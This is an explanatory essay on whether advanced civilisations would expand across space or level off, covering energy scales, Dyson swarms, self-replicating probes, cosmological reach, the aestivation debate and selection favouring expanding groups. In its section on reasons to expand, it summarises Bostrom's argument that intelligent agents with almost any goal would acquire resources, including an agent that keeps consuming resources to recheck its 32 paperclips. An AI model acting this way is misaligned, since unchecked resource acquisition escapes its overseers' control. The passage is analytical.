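# Whether advanced civilisations would expand or level off, and what competition for resources means for war between them

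## What is being asked, and the quantities involved

Since the 1960s astronomers, physicists, economists and philosophers have argued over what a technological civilisation would do once it could travel between the stars. Some expect civilisations to expand by default, taking control of matter and energy in one new star system after another and later in new galaxies. Others expect them to level off, meaning that their growth comes to a lasting end, because they choose to stop, physical limits stop them or their settlements fail. Astronomers have never observed a civilisation other than our own, so both sides argue from indirect evidence.

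The argument linking expansion to war is that expanding civilisations will eventually meet, may want the same stars, and may fight over them. A common proposal is that the side with more energy would win. Any of these steps could fail. Two civilisations might start too far apart ever to meet. They might divide the space between them, or find that a star system is so much easier to hold than to take that extra energy helps little.

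The physicist S. Jay Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015) models the early part of this chain. Each expanding civilisation starts at a random point and grows in all directions until it runs into another, like a bubble in boiling water. If enough of them start, they will meet. Olson also assumes that expanders try to control as much matter as they can use. The model leaves out war because it assumes that every expander already has the best technology physics allows and that nobody retakes settled space. Anyone who thinks that the side with more energy wins has to reject the assumption about settled space.

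Olson's argument does not require every civilisation to expand. In his model, those that stay at home hold a negligible share of the universe's resources and do not get in the way of the others. So an argument that most civilisations level off does not refute the first step. To do that, it would have to apply to very nearly all of them.

### Two ways to level off

"Levelling off" can mean that a civilisation stops increasing its energy use or that it stops expanding its territory, and it could do one without the other.

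Humanity's energy use has grown without the settlement of new planets. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* reports that world energy demand has risen six-fold in 75 years, or about 2.4 per cent a year. Such growth could continue for a very long way around a single star, and the star's light is not the limit. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) notes that stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as starlight, while matter spiralling into a black hole gives up 5.7 per cent of its mass as light. A civilisation that could exploit this might raise its power use far above the output of its own stars, but it would be drawing on a finite stock of matter, which faster use would exhaust sooner.

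The reverse, gaining territory without using much more energy, is stranger but just as possible. Ord describes a civilisation that wants to go unnoticed. It settles galaxy after galaxy, but in each one it delays any activity visible from afar until the light from that activity could no longer warn anyone in the civilisation's path. Its territory would grow for billions of years while its energy use barely rose. Ord thinks a patient civilisation might lose little by waiting, since the starlight wasted in the meantime may be a small part of the energy it could eventually use.

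A civilisation might also stop in both senses. Anders Sandberg, who studies the physical limits on long-range futures, described an example in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in which humanity copies its minds into software and runs them indefinitely on solar panels covering part of the Sahara. He doubts this would last, because sooner or later somebody would want to see what is out there.

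Levelling off in territory matters first for the question of war. Civilisations that stop spreading while still far apart will not collide, however much power they use. Capping energy use does not rule out a collision, because a civilisation can keep spreading while using little energy.

### Power, from a planet to a galaxy

A civilisation's energy use is usually measured on the scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. Volkan Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, quotes the original definitions. Type I was a civilisation at about the level of Earth at the time, using 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II controlled the energy output of its star, 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III that of its galaxy, 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

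Type I has since changed its meaning. Most writers now take it as the power of the sunlight that falls on a planet, a reading that Gurses traces back no further than 1994. For Earth Ord puts this at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, some 50,000 times Kardashev's figure. Gurses himself uses a continuous version of the scale,

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is power in watts. K1, K2 and K3 then stand for exactly 10¹⁶, 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ watts, whatever the planet, star or galaxy.

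| | Power in watts | Multiple of the line above | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity in 2025 | 2 × 10¹³ | | 0.73 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2 billion | 2.06 |
| The Milky Way's starlight | about 10³⁷ | 26 billion | 3.1 |

The figure for humanity is rounded. Gurses uses a world energy supply of 600.3 exajoules for 2025, an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports the International Energy Agency's total as 655 exajoules, or about 2.1 × 10¹³ watts. This difference is trivial compared with the other gaps in the table.

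Exponential growth at a constant rate would close even these gaps quickly. At 1 per cent a year, the rate Kardashev assumed, humanity would be using the Sun's entire output in about 3,100 years. At the 2.4 per cent average of the past 75 years, it would take about 1,300. But the rate does not hold steady. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) compares his curve with six decades of data and finds that they diverge substantially. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports that demand grew by only 1.3 per cent that year.

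The scale measures power, not territory. Centauri Dreams, in *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014), notes that the definitions leave unclear whether a Type II civilisation must harness its own star or can draw a comparable amount of energy from anywhere. A civilisation that fully exploits one star and another that draws 4 × 10²⁰ watts from each of a million stars would both count as Type II, but they would be very different targets for an attacker.

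### Dyson swarms and waste heat

To use all of a star's light, a civilisation would have to surround the star with collectors. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson checked whether the Solar System has enough material. He imagined spreading the mass of Jupiter around the Sun at twice Earth's distance, which gives a layer two or three metres thick, with about 200 grams per square centimetre. Taking Jupiter apart would need as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years.

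*Some Thoughts on Dyson Spheres* (2016) describes a Dyson sphere as a large number of colonies, each in its own orbit, rather than the solid shell readers often picture. "Dyson swarm" is the better name for this. A swarm doesn't need a material strong enough to hold up a shell, and its builders can add to it piece by piece.

Dyson expected such things on the Malthusian argument that population and industry grow until matter and energy run short. He suggested that this may have happened elsewhere, but did not forecast it for the Solar System. His civilisation's energy use levels off once it uses all the light of its star, and he did not ask whether it would then send anyone to the next star.

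What made the idea useful to astronomers was waste heat. Any use of energy finally turns it into heat, and a structure in space gets rid of heat by radiating it. A swarm that absorbs all of a star's light must therefore give off the same power again, at a temperature that depends on its size:

T = (L / 4πR²σ)^¼,

where L is the star's output, R the radius of the swarm and σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. With the Sun's output and Dyson's radius of about 3 × 10¹¹ metres, T comes to roughly 278 kelvin, a little above the freezing point of water. A body that warm shines mostly in the infrared, at a wavelength near 10 microns. From far away the star would look dark in visible light and bright in the infrared. A bigger swarm would be cooler and would radiate at longer wavelengths, but the total power would be the same. The way round this that Gurses mentions is a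 sink colder than the sky, such as a black hole.

Waste heat also matters on planets. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) divides humanity's current power use by the Earth's surface area and gets about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with around 240 from absorbed sunlight. The human contribution is tiny, but it rises in proportion to energy use, so a civilisation that stays on one planet cannot increase its energy use indefinitely.

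### Self-replicating probes

The central idea about expanding into territory is the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that mines local material on arrival and builds copies of itself, which fly on and do the same. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of the signs by which astronomers might recognise alien technology, stresses how quickly such probes multiply. If every probe makes two more, 37 rounds of copying are enough for more than 10¹¹ probes, about one for each star in the Milky Way. Travel would take nearly all the time. Published estimates cited in the review put the exploration of the galactic disc at 50 million to one billion years, with craft moving far below the speed of light. The galaxy is much older than that, at about 13 billion years, so Michael Hart and Frank Tipler could answer the Fermi question, why nobody seems to have come,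 by concluding that humanity is alone.

Expansion appeals to the sender because it would take so little to start. Olson says settling the universe would require "exactly one probe with general replication capabilities" and good enough instructions. Nobody has built such a machine, and he accepts that his model would need heavy modification if technology turned out not to allow it. Much of the case that expansion could be fast and need few resources from the sender depends on this probe.

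### How far anyone could go

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so some galaxies are already beyond the reach of any craft that leaves today, even one moving at the speed of light. The galaxies still within reach make up the reachable universe. Ord finds its radius by subtracting the distance that light from the Big Bang has covered so far from the distance it would eventually cover. Measured in today's distances, these are 46.4 billion and 62.9 billion light-years, so the farthest that anything leaving now could get is 16.5 billion light-years.

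About 20 billion galaxies lie within that radius, fewer than one in twenty of those in the observable universe. Roughly three of them become unreachable each year. In about 150 billion years, only the Local Group will still be reachable. It consists of about 55 galaxies, including ours, held together by gravity.

A craft that keeps up a fraction f of light speed can go only f times as far as light, so the volume it can reach scales with the cube of f. At a tenth of light speed, the 20 billion reachable galaxies fall to about 20 million. Even at light speed, a traveller who means to come home can visit only about 2 billion. Two civilisations starting out today more than 33 billion light-years apart, twice the reachable radius, could never affect each other or both affect the same thing.

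All these numbers assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Ord warned in 2021 that this was not settled, and newer evidence has weakened the case for it. Ioannis Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, reports that three years of galaxy measurements from the DESI instrument, combined with data on the radiation left over from the early universe, favour a dark energy that changes over time. In one model he fits, the probability that expansion stops and the universe collapses is 93.8 per cent. That figure depends on his starting assumptions, the universe does not collapse in the model's best fit, and he cannot say when a collapse would begin. A collapse would replace Ord's horizon with a time limit. Until cosmologists agree on a replacement, 16.5 billion light-years is the figure to use, though it remains uncertain.

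Most conflicts would take place over far shorter distances. Three of these recur in the arguments about war.

| | Distance in light-years | Light lag, one way | Light lag, there and back | Journey at a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.2 | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 42 years |
| Width of the Milky Way | 100,000 | 100,000 years | 200,000 years | 1 million years |
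| Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | 2.5 million | 2.5 million years | 5 million years | 25 million years |

Light lag is the delay in seeing or affecting something far away. An observer on Earth sees Proxima Centauri as it was 4.2 years ago, and an order sent in response takes another 4.2 years to arrive, by which time the news it was based on is more than eight years old. For Andromeda, the news would be five million years old. Lag also makes it harder to treat a large civilisation as a single party. Sandberg points out that one side of an intergalactic civilisation might make a deal with aliens and be unable to tell the other side for a billion years.

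### What counts as evidence

Physics gives the firmest evidence. There is little dispute about the Sun's output, the need to shed heat or the speed of light, and the open question about dark energy affects only the largest scales. But we can use physics only to work out what a civilisation could do, not what it would want.

Writers use economic and evolutionary models to study what advanced civilisations would want and how they would behave, but these models are only as reliable as their assumptions. Olson's model, for instance, fits what astronomers see only if aggressive expanders are rare, so he has to assume that they are.

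Human history offers cases of expansion, collapse, war and settlement. Sandberg draws on it when he says that civilisations seem to have a half-life, meaning that their risk of collapse does not appear to rise with age, which suggests that collapse is due more to bad luck than to decay. But all the cases come from one species on one planet, and none of those societies had to wait years for a message to arrive.

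Astronomical searches are the only direct test, and *Kardashev's Conundrum* reports that surveys have found no confirmed Type II civilisation. Vidal and colleagues add that the search has focused mainly on radio signals since it began, and that nobody knows whether it will ever succeed. An infrared survey that finds nothing is decent evidence against bright Dyson swarms in the region it covered, but much weaker evidence against the quiet expansion Ord describes, in which settlers arrive long before they do anything visible.

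## Why almost any goal gives a reason to expand, and what expansion would cost

Nobody knows what an advanced civilisation would want. According to the main argument for expansion, its aims hardly matter, because a civilisation needs matter and energy to do anything at all. Civilisations with very different aims would therefore share a reason to gather more of both.

The best-known version of the idea concerns artificial agents. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue similar intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, because these help with nearly everything else. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković apply the idea to civilisations in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2016). A civilisation that values some state of the world, such as happiness or knowledge, could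 produce more of it with more resources. One that values activity for its own sake would also need resources, because any action with a noticeable effect changes information somewhere, and that uses resources. A civilisation unsure of its own values would have a further reason to acquire resources, since having more would let it provide for several possible values.

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that the argument holds so widely. He uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would choose. He finds some general tendencies, including a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, but no better than even odds that the agent will choose to acquire resources. This is a fair objection to treating the argument as a law of rational choice, but it is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that starlight and metal can serve most purposes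 a civilisation is likely to have.

### When more is still better

The strength of this reason depends on whether a civilisation can ever have enough resources. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, describes values for which it cannot. If a civilisation counts each person's welfare in full, however many other people there are, and gives a life in the distant future the same weight as one today, then the billionth star is worth as much to it as the first. He thinks a civilisation would always gain from more resources even if some of what it values, such as diversity, brought diminishing returns, as long as another significant part kept growing with resources.

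Beyond some point, more resources may add little to personal comfort. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means. A civilisation that wanted only comfort might therefore run out of uses for new stars early and level off. But Bostrom suspects that advanced technology would open up new uses for resources, such as enlarging minds and prolonging lives.

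A civilisation may keep using more resources even after it has fully achieved its goal. *The Superintelligent Will* gives the example of an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32, for as long as the extra checks didn't require it to give up anything it cared about. Whether such an agent expands depends on what it would have to give up to do so.

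Safety is another reason to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, point out that a nearby supernova could wipe out a civilisation living around a few stars, and an internal war could wipe out one living in a single galaxy. They add that a civilisation with no use for distant galaxies might still occupy them so that nobody else could use them against it.

### What delay costs

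Bostrom also estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying expansion. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10¹³ stars, and that a planet-sized computer at each could carry out 10⁴² operations a second. If simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. A century of delay then loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or some 10²⁹ a second. If each star instead supported ten billion biological people, he calculates that the loss would still be more than 10¹³ lives a second.

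These numbers matter only to someone who thinks creating more happy people is a benefit. Bostrom also considers the view that we owe things mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, failing to create those extra lives is no loss, and expansion matters to people alive today only if some might live long enough to enjoy it.

Bostrom counts the loss from stars burning their fuel while nobody uses the light. The expansion of space adds another loss, because galaxies keep passing out of reach. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia chapter, puts the limit of what we can now reach at a redshift of about 1.8, where light from a galaxy arrives with its wavelength stretched 2.8 times. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure image of a small patch of sky, are already past that limit. Olson sees this as a reason for any civilisation that wants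 to coordinate resources on a scale larger than a galaxy cluster to expand quickly.

The loss is slow, though, compared with what remains. At Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, a century's delay loses about 300 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, and losing 1 per cent of them would take some 67 million years. Bostrom similarly compares delays of years or decades with the billions of years that galaxies last, and estimates that cutting the risk of extinction or permanent collapse by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A civilisation without rivals therefore has a strong reason to expand eventually but hardly any reason to hurry.

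### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg give the most detailed estimate of the resources expansion would require. They assume that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, and that machines will be able to do any task people can. They treat self-copying machines as achievable because living things copy themselves.

Their plan begins by turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the equivalent of a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They think a far thinner film supported by struts would be enough.

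Lifting all of Mercury out of its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, or about 80 minutes of the Sun's entire output. The swarm of collectors supplies this energy as it grows. At first, one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface powers machines that dig up rock, throw it into space and make it into collectors, which beam more power back to the machines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, that half the material is suitable for making collectors, and that new collectors take five years to come into service.

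On those figures, a square kilometre of collectors lifts enough material in five years to make about 670 more, so six rounds would cover the sphere. The full calculation gives 31 years to dismantle the whole planet, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. Because the growth is exponential, halving the panels' efficiency would add only a few years. The plan requires machinery that can mine, refine and build with no people present, and can also reproduce its own factories.

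### Launching the probes and stopping them

Once the swarm is running, fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate objects with magnetic coils, fire the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of the energy supplied becomes the probes' kinetic energy. Each probe heads straight for its own galaxy instead of hopping from star to star. A coasting probe uses no fuel, so a more distant galaxy only takes longer to reach. Two or three rounds of copying would be enough to reach every star within range.

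The part of the probe that arrives is a replicator, which copies itself. "Eternity in Six Hours" uses a replicator mass of 30 grams, partly because the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and contain everything needed to build a large structure that makes more acorns. Its upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

The probe weighs much more than the replicator because it has to stop. There is no launcher at the far end, so it carries a rocket, and the relativistic rocket equation gives the mass it must start with:

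Δv = c tanh[(I/c) ln(m₀/m₁)],

where Δv is the speed the probe must lose, c is the speed of light, m₀ is its launch mass, m₁ is the mass of the replicator and I measures how much push the rocket gets from its fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg put I/c at 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.084 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. The mass rises very steeply with speed. A fission rocket needs 31 tonnes at launch to stop 30 grams from half the speed of light, and 32 million tonnes to stop it from 80 per cent.

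Dust is the other hazard. They imagine a probe that folds up to a cross-section of one square centimetre and can survive a grenade blast. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit it that hard. For one probe to arrive, the number that must set out is

R = exp(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A the cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. At 99 per cent of light speed R comes to about 31, which they round up to 40. The slower probes travel in pairs.

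All of these probes coast, and the expansion of space slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. They therefore don't get as far as the craft in Ord's calculation, which keep up their speed.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter | No rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed, share of light speed | 50% | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| Launch mass | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Reach in light-years | 4.0 billion | 7.6 billion | 13.3 billion | 13.3 billion |
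| Bright galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion |
| Probes launched | 231 million | 1.5 billion | 165 billion | 165 billion |
| Swarm's full output needed, 30-gram replicator | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
| Swarm's full output needed, 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

The six hours in the paper's title refer to the fusion case. The probes without rockets rely on the expansion of space to slow them down, so they suit only the most distant targets. The fission probes are the least speculative, but they reach about 3 per cent as many galaxies as the antimatter probes.

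### Which assumptions carry the result

Some errors in this plan would hardly matter. For example, if the swarm collected half as much light, the launches would take twice as long. Errors in quantities that appear in an exponent are more dangerous, and Armstrong and Sandberg themselves name rocket efficiency and dust as the plan's weakest points.

They assume that a fission rocket gets 90 per cent of the energy theoretically available from its fuel. At 50 per cent, which they think current reactor designs could exceed, the fission probe's launch mass would rise about a hundredfold to 3,500 tonnes, and the launches would take two days of the swarm's output instead of half an hour. Dust could have a larger effect, since with ten times as many dangerous grains, their formula gives roughly 700 trillion probes for each of the farthest galaxies at 99 per cent of light speed. They accept that dust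 at that density would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, at least without shielding.

Dust is also much thicker inside galaxies than between them, so launching directly from the Sun may not work. They propose adding staging points roughly ten thousand light-years outside the Milky Way, but someone would have to settle those first, and the six-hour figure does not include that work.

The energy needed to launch the probes depends most on the mass of the replicator. Increasing that mass from 30 grams to 500 tonnes raises the energy from minutes and hours of the swarm's full output to centuries and millennia. Using the less efficient fission rocket as well raises it to nearly 100,000 years. That is short next to the lifetime of a star, but too long for the launch to be the side project that Armstrong and Sandberg suggest. The probes would also have to work after billions of years in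 flight, and no engineer has experience of that.

The number of hours is therefore unreliable, but launching would take little energy compared with what a star gives off even if the estimate contained large errors. This conclusion fails if self-copying machines are impossible, if they cannot survive the journey or if space is much dustier than astronomers think.

### From one galaxy to the next

Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, uses this result to argue that a civilisation already using a whole galaxy would probably expand further. It must have mastered travel between stars, and according to Armstrong and Sandberg, travel between galaxies mainly takes longer. It cannot be averse to expansion, since it has already spread across about 10¹¹ stars, and it must see some value in distant resources. If self-copying craft let it expand using few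 resources, even a mild preference for continuing at any one of those stars would be enough to take it to other galaxies.

Olson uses "probably" in a weak sense. His conclusions hold if one such civilisation in ten keeps expanding, but would need revising if only one in a thousand did. He calls the hypothesis "far from self-evident" and offers it as a default assumption. It applies only to civilisations that have already filled a galaxy, so it does not imply that a civilisation with one star would ever leave it.

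A civilisation could fill the Milky Way in short hops, each bringing benefits within decades or centuries, but an expedition to Andromeda would bring none for millions of years.

### Gathering now, computing later

A civilisation could take territory long before using it. Sandberg and colleagues propose that some early civilisations expanded, secured matter and now do almost nothing while they wait for the universe to cool, and that this is why nobody sees them. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through the hot season.

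The reason lies in the physics of computing. Erasing one bit of information gives off at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of whatever takes up the heat. A computer can in principle avoid most erasures by running its steps reversibly, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors. A fixed store of energy therefore pays for more erasures when the surroundings are colder.

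The radiation left over from the Big Bang is at about 3 kelvin today. It cools as space expands, and after about 1.4 trillion years the temperature of empty space will level off near 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Each joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By that reckoning, the mass of the Earth, turned into energy, could eventually power more computation than the observable universe could today. Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilisation might start sooner. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which the background reaches in some 270 billion years, quantum effects cause most of the errors and further cooling stops helping. Starting then would reduce the gain per joule to roughly 300 million times.

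A civilisation of this kind would hold a vast territory while using very little energy for a very long time. It would have to leave automatic systems in place to stop latecomers from taking its matter and its own members from using it early.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the physics behind the hypothesis. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the heat from erasing data has to go into the background radiation, but Bennett and colleagues reply that it can go into anything that is not yet as disordered as it could be. The resource a civilisation uses up is negentropy, the gap between a system's present entropy and the highest entropy it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of data whatever the temperature of space.

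Suppose a civilisation owns a hot body and a cold one. An engine running between them can power the erasures and put the entropy into the cold body, and can go on doing so until the two reach the same temperature. If S is the present entropy of the two bodies together and S_max its highest value, both in units of k, the number of bits erased is at most

(S_max − S) / ln 2.

The temperature of the background radiation does not appear in the calculation, so a civilisation gains nothing by waiting. *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson's own account of the dispute, gives everyday examples of such a resource, including a charged battery and a raised weight.

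Bennett and colleagues do find a case in which patience pays. Once a civilisation has run all its matter down to a single temperature T_R, it can still exploit the difference between that and a colder background at temperature T. The number of bits it can erase is then

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)),

where C is the heat capacity of its matter. N grows roughly in proportion to 1/T as the background cools, so a civilisation in that position should wait. But it would reach that position only after taking control of all the matter it could get and using it up. Until then, it could use spare matter to build containers for some of the background radiation and use those as further places to put entropy. Even cold, inert matter would be worth having for this, so the cooling of space becomes an extra reason to expand. Their model leaves out much of cosmology, and they say it is unclear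 whether a more realistic one would reward waiting at all.

Their reply looks sound, and Sandberg told them they had summarised his argument fairly. But the dispute affects only when a civilisation would use its matter, not whether it should expand, because both sides conclude that it should collect the matter first.

Even a civilisation that waited would have reason to act. Armstrong's objection to his own hypothesis, in *Hidden universal expansion*, is that a sleeping civilisation should still have machines gathering intergalactic gas and keeping stars from drifting out of their galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues find that starlight carries off too little of a star's mass to be worth preventing, but that the expansion of space takes far more. A civilisation that brought matter home before it passed out of reach might collect about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster, or about a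 hundredth of that if it could not use diffuse gas and dark matter as fuel. Moving that much matter would turn much of the mass of whole galaxies into radiation, which would be very hard to hide.

### What could outweigh the reason to expand

A civilisation with a reason to expand might still not do so, for example because it is impatient. *The Superintelligent Will* argues that discounting the future would not stop expansion, because it shrinks the cost of launching a probe in a hundred million years by the same factor as the benefit. That is right if the benefit follows soon after the cost. A probe travelling to Proxima Centauri at a tenth of light speed would arrive after 42 years. A civilisation that discounts at 5 per cent a year would value the star at about an eighth of what it would be worth at once, which is still far more than a cheap probe. But reaching Andromeda would take at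 least 2.5 million years. Over that time, discounting at even a hundredth of 1 per cent a year divides the benefit by more than 10¹⁰⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in a galaxy. A slightly impatient civilisation could therefore fill its own galaxy and never send anything to the next.

Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilisations to be patient. A civilisation that has made itself safe has less reason to doubt that it will survive to benefit from waiting, and one that runs as software could pause itself in the meantime. Both points are plausible, but they don't rule out a civilisation whose members care more about the near future.

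Risk is another obstacle to expansion. *The Superintelligent Will* notes that a singleton, a single highest decision-maker for a whole civilisation, might refuse to develop a technology that could threaten its own stability. Self-copying probes are an obvious candidate, because they would build industry in places the sender could neither see nor reach in time to intervene, and the descendants of the first settlers might become rivals. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that their plan needs only two or three rounds of copying, which leaves little opportunity for the settlers' aims to drift. This may keep the probes' instructions stable, but it seems less likely to stop the aims of the societies that grow up afterwards from drifting.

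Distance also reduces what some civilisations would gain from expanding. A civilisation that values knowledge shared by all its members would have little use for territory far outside its own supercluster, because the expansion of space will eventually cut off contact. Losing contact would not matter to a civilisation that values the happiness of whoever lives in that territory.

A civilisation that decided to stay at home would still have to enforce that decision on its own members. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that as a civilisation's available energy grows, groups within it will come closer to being able to launch probes by themselves. Some would want to spread their values or religion, and others would just want to get away.

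## How selection would favour the groups that expand

If a civilisation does not hold its members back, expansion could come to dominate it even if almost all of them would rather stay at home, because only the few who leave gain territory. Biologists use the same kind of selection argument to explain how a rare trait spreads through a population. The argument holds even if expansion is good for no one.

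The argument requires that groups differ in how ready they are to expand, that a group's colonies at least partly inherit its readiness, and that the groups more ready to expand end up with more territory. A group here can be anything that founds colonies and passes on its ways to them, such as a religion, a company or the population of a star system.

### A worked example

Imagine 100 groups with equal territory. One of them doubles its territory every 1,000 years by founding colonies that go on to do the same, and the other 99 stay put. If p is the expanders' share of all territory at the start, their share after n doublings is

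s = p2ⁿ / (p2ⁿ + 1 − p).

With p at 1 per cent, the expanders hold 39 per cent of the territory after 6,000 years and 56 per cent after 7,000. After ten doublings they have 1,024 units and the others still have 99, so the expanders hold about 91 per cent, and a visitor landing at a random spot would very probably meet them. The other 99 groups have lost no territory and have not changed their minds, so a poll of the original groups would still find 99 per cent against expansion.

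Selection would still favour expanding groups if many of their colonies did not inherit the urge to expand. If half of all new colonies lost it, the groups still expanding would hold 27 per cent of the territory after 10,000 years. Together with the colonies they had founded that stayed put, they would hold 54 per cent after 10,000 years and more than 98 per cent after 20,000. Expanding groups would die out only if existing ones gave up expansion at a faster rate than new expanding colonies appeared. The physicist Claudius Gros has modelled colonies that lose the urge to expand.

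The example needs empty space, because ten doublings take the civilisation to about eleven times its original territory. On a full planet, no group could grow that much without taking land from others, and the groups that wanted to stay put would have a reason to resist. Expansion into unclaimed star systems would not meet that resistance, because nobody owns them.

The doubling also could not go on for long. At one doubling every 1,000 years, a group with a single star would hold the whole Milky Way after about 37,000 years, which is less time than light takes to cross it. Before then, most colonies would be surrounded by settled stars, and only those on the frontier could still expand. The expanders' territory could then grow no faster than the cube of the time elapsed. Their share would still rise, because the other groups' territory would not be growing.

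### Evidence from species and societies on Earth

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use selection to defend a central assumption of their model, that some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they hold. They argue that competing species, cultures and organisations on Earth have tended to move into unoccupied territory whenever they could. Where the new territory helped them to reproduce, repeated rounds of expansion often selected for the behaviour that led them to expand. They think individuals' motives are mostly irrelevant to this.

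They also argue that, without wide coordination, a spread that stalls or reverses in one place rarely stops everywhere. Diseases, migrating peoples and new inventions all spread through many uncoordinated local events, which often add up to a steady trend. In space, if one colony gave up, its neighbours could go round it or fill the gap, so expansion would end only if every part of the frontier stopped. Hanson and colleagues expect the distances and times involved to make large-scale coordination difficult.

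They call these tendencies "hardly iron laws of nature" and accept that the chance of any one civilisation expanding like this may be tiny. But they argue, much as Olson does, that a few exceptions could still have a vastly disproportionate effect. This argument supports a claim about who would hold most of the universe much better than it supports a forecast for any particular civilisation, including ours.

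The only study cited for the claim about Earth's history is Hudson, Brown and Shine (2016), *It is lonely at the front*, which is about cane toads. People introduced the toads to Australia, where they have spread across the tropical north for some 80 years. Hudson and colleagues explain that an invasion should produce faster animals because the fastest toads reach the front first and breed with each other before the slower ones arrive. They also report an extensive literature finding that animals and plants typically evolve to spread faster during an invasion, for example through larger wings or seeds that drift further.

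Their own results are more mixed. They measured the limbs of more than 3,000 wild toads at 67 sites in Australia and Hawaii, because toads with longer hind legs travel further in a day. Relative to body size, limbs were shortest in populations that had arrived 11 to 20 years earlier and longer again at the front. Females had their longest limbs at the front, but males had theirs in the oldest populations. The team also raised 489 toads in captivity and estimated from them that inheritance accounts for only 2 to 17 per cent of the variation in limb measurements. The study supports selection at a frontier, but suggests that the effect on any one trait can be weak and can change direction.

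Selection may also reverse once the frontier has moved on. Kelehear and Shine (2020), in *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*, dissected more than 1,200 toads at one Australian site over the three years after the species arrived. The toads with longer legs and narrower heads, which are better at travelling, had smaller reproductive organs. After the front passed, less mobile toads that put more into breeding gradually replaced them. If something similar happened to a civilisation, its long-settled interior could fill with groups that had levelled off while its frontier kept moving.

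The toads inherit their traits through genes, whereas the groups in the worked example would pass on customs and aims. The rise of farming is a closer parallel. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses it to show how competition can produce an outcome that almost nobody would have chosen. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, but early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they replaced. This is good evidence that a way of life can spread without making people better off. It is weaker evidence about how groups would expand into empty space, since the farmers took land that other people were already using.

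Recent history seems to be evidence against the argument, because many countries keep customs and laws that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi cites the many countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. One explanation Assadi gives is that technology has been changing too fast for competition to spread the practices that work best at any one stage. If technological progress eventually slowed, competition would have more time to spread them. Expansion across a galaxy would take millions of years, which is probably long enough for that to happen.

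### What could keep selection from deciding

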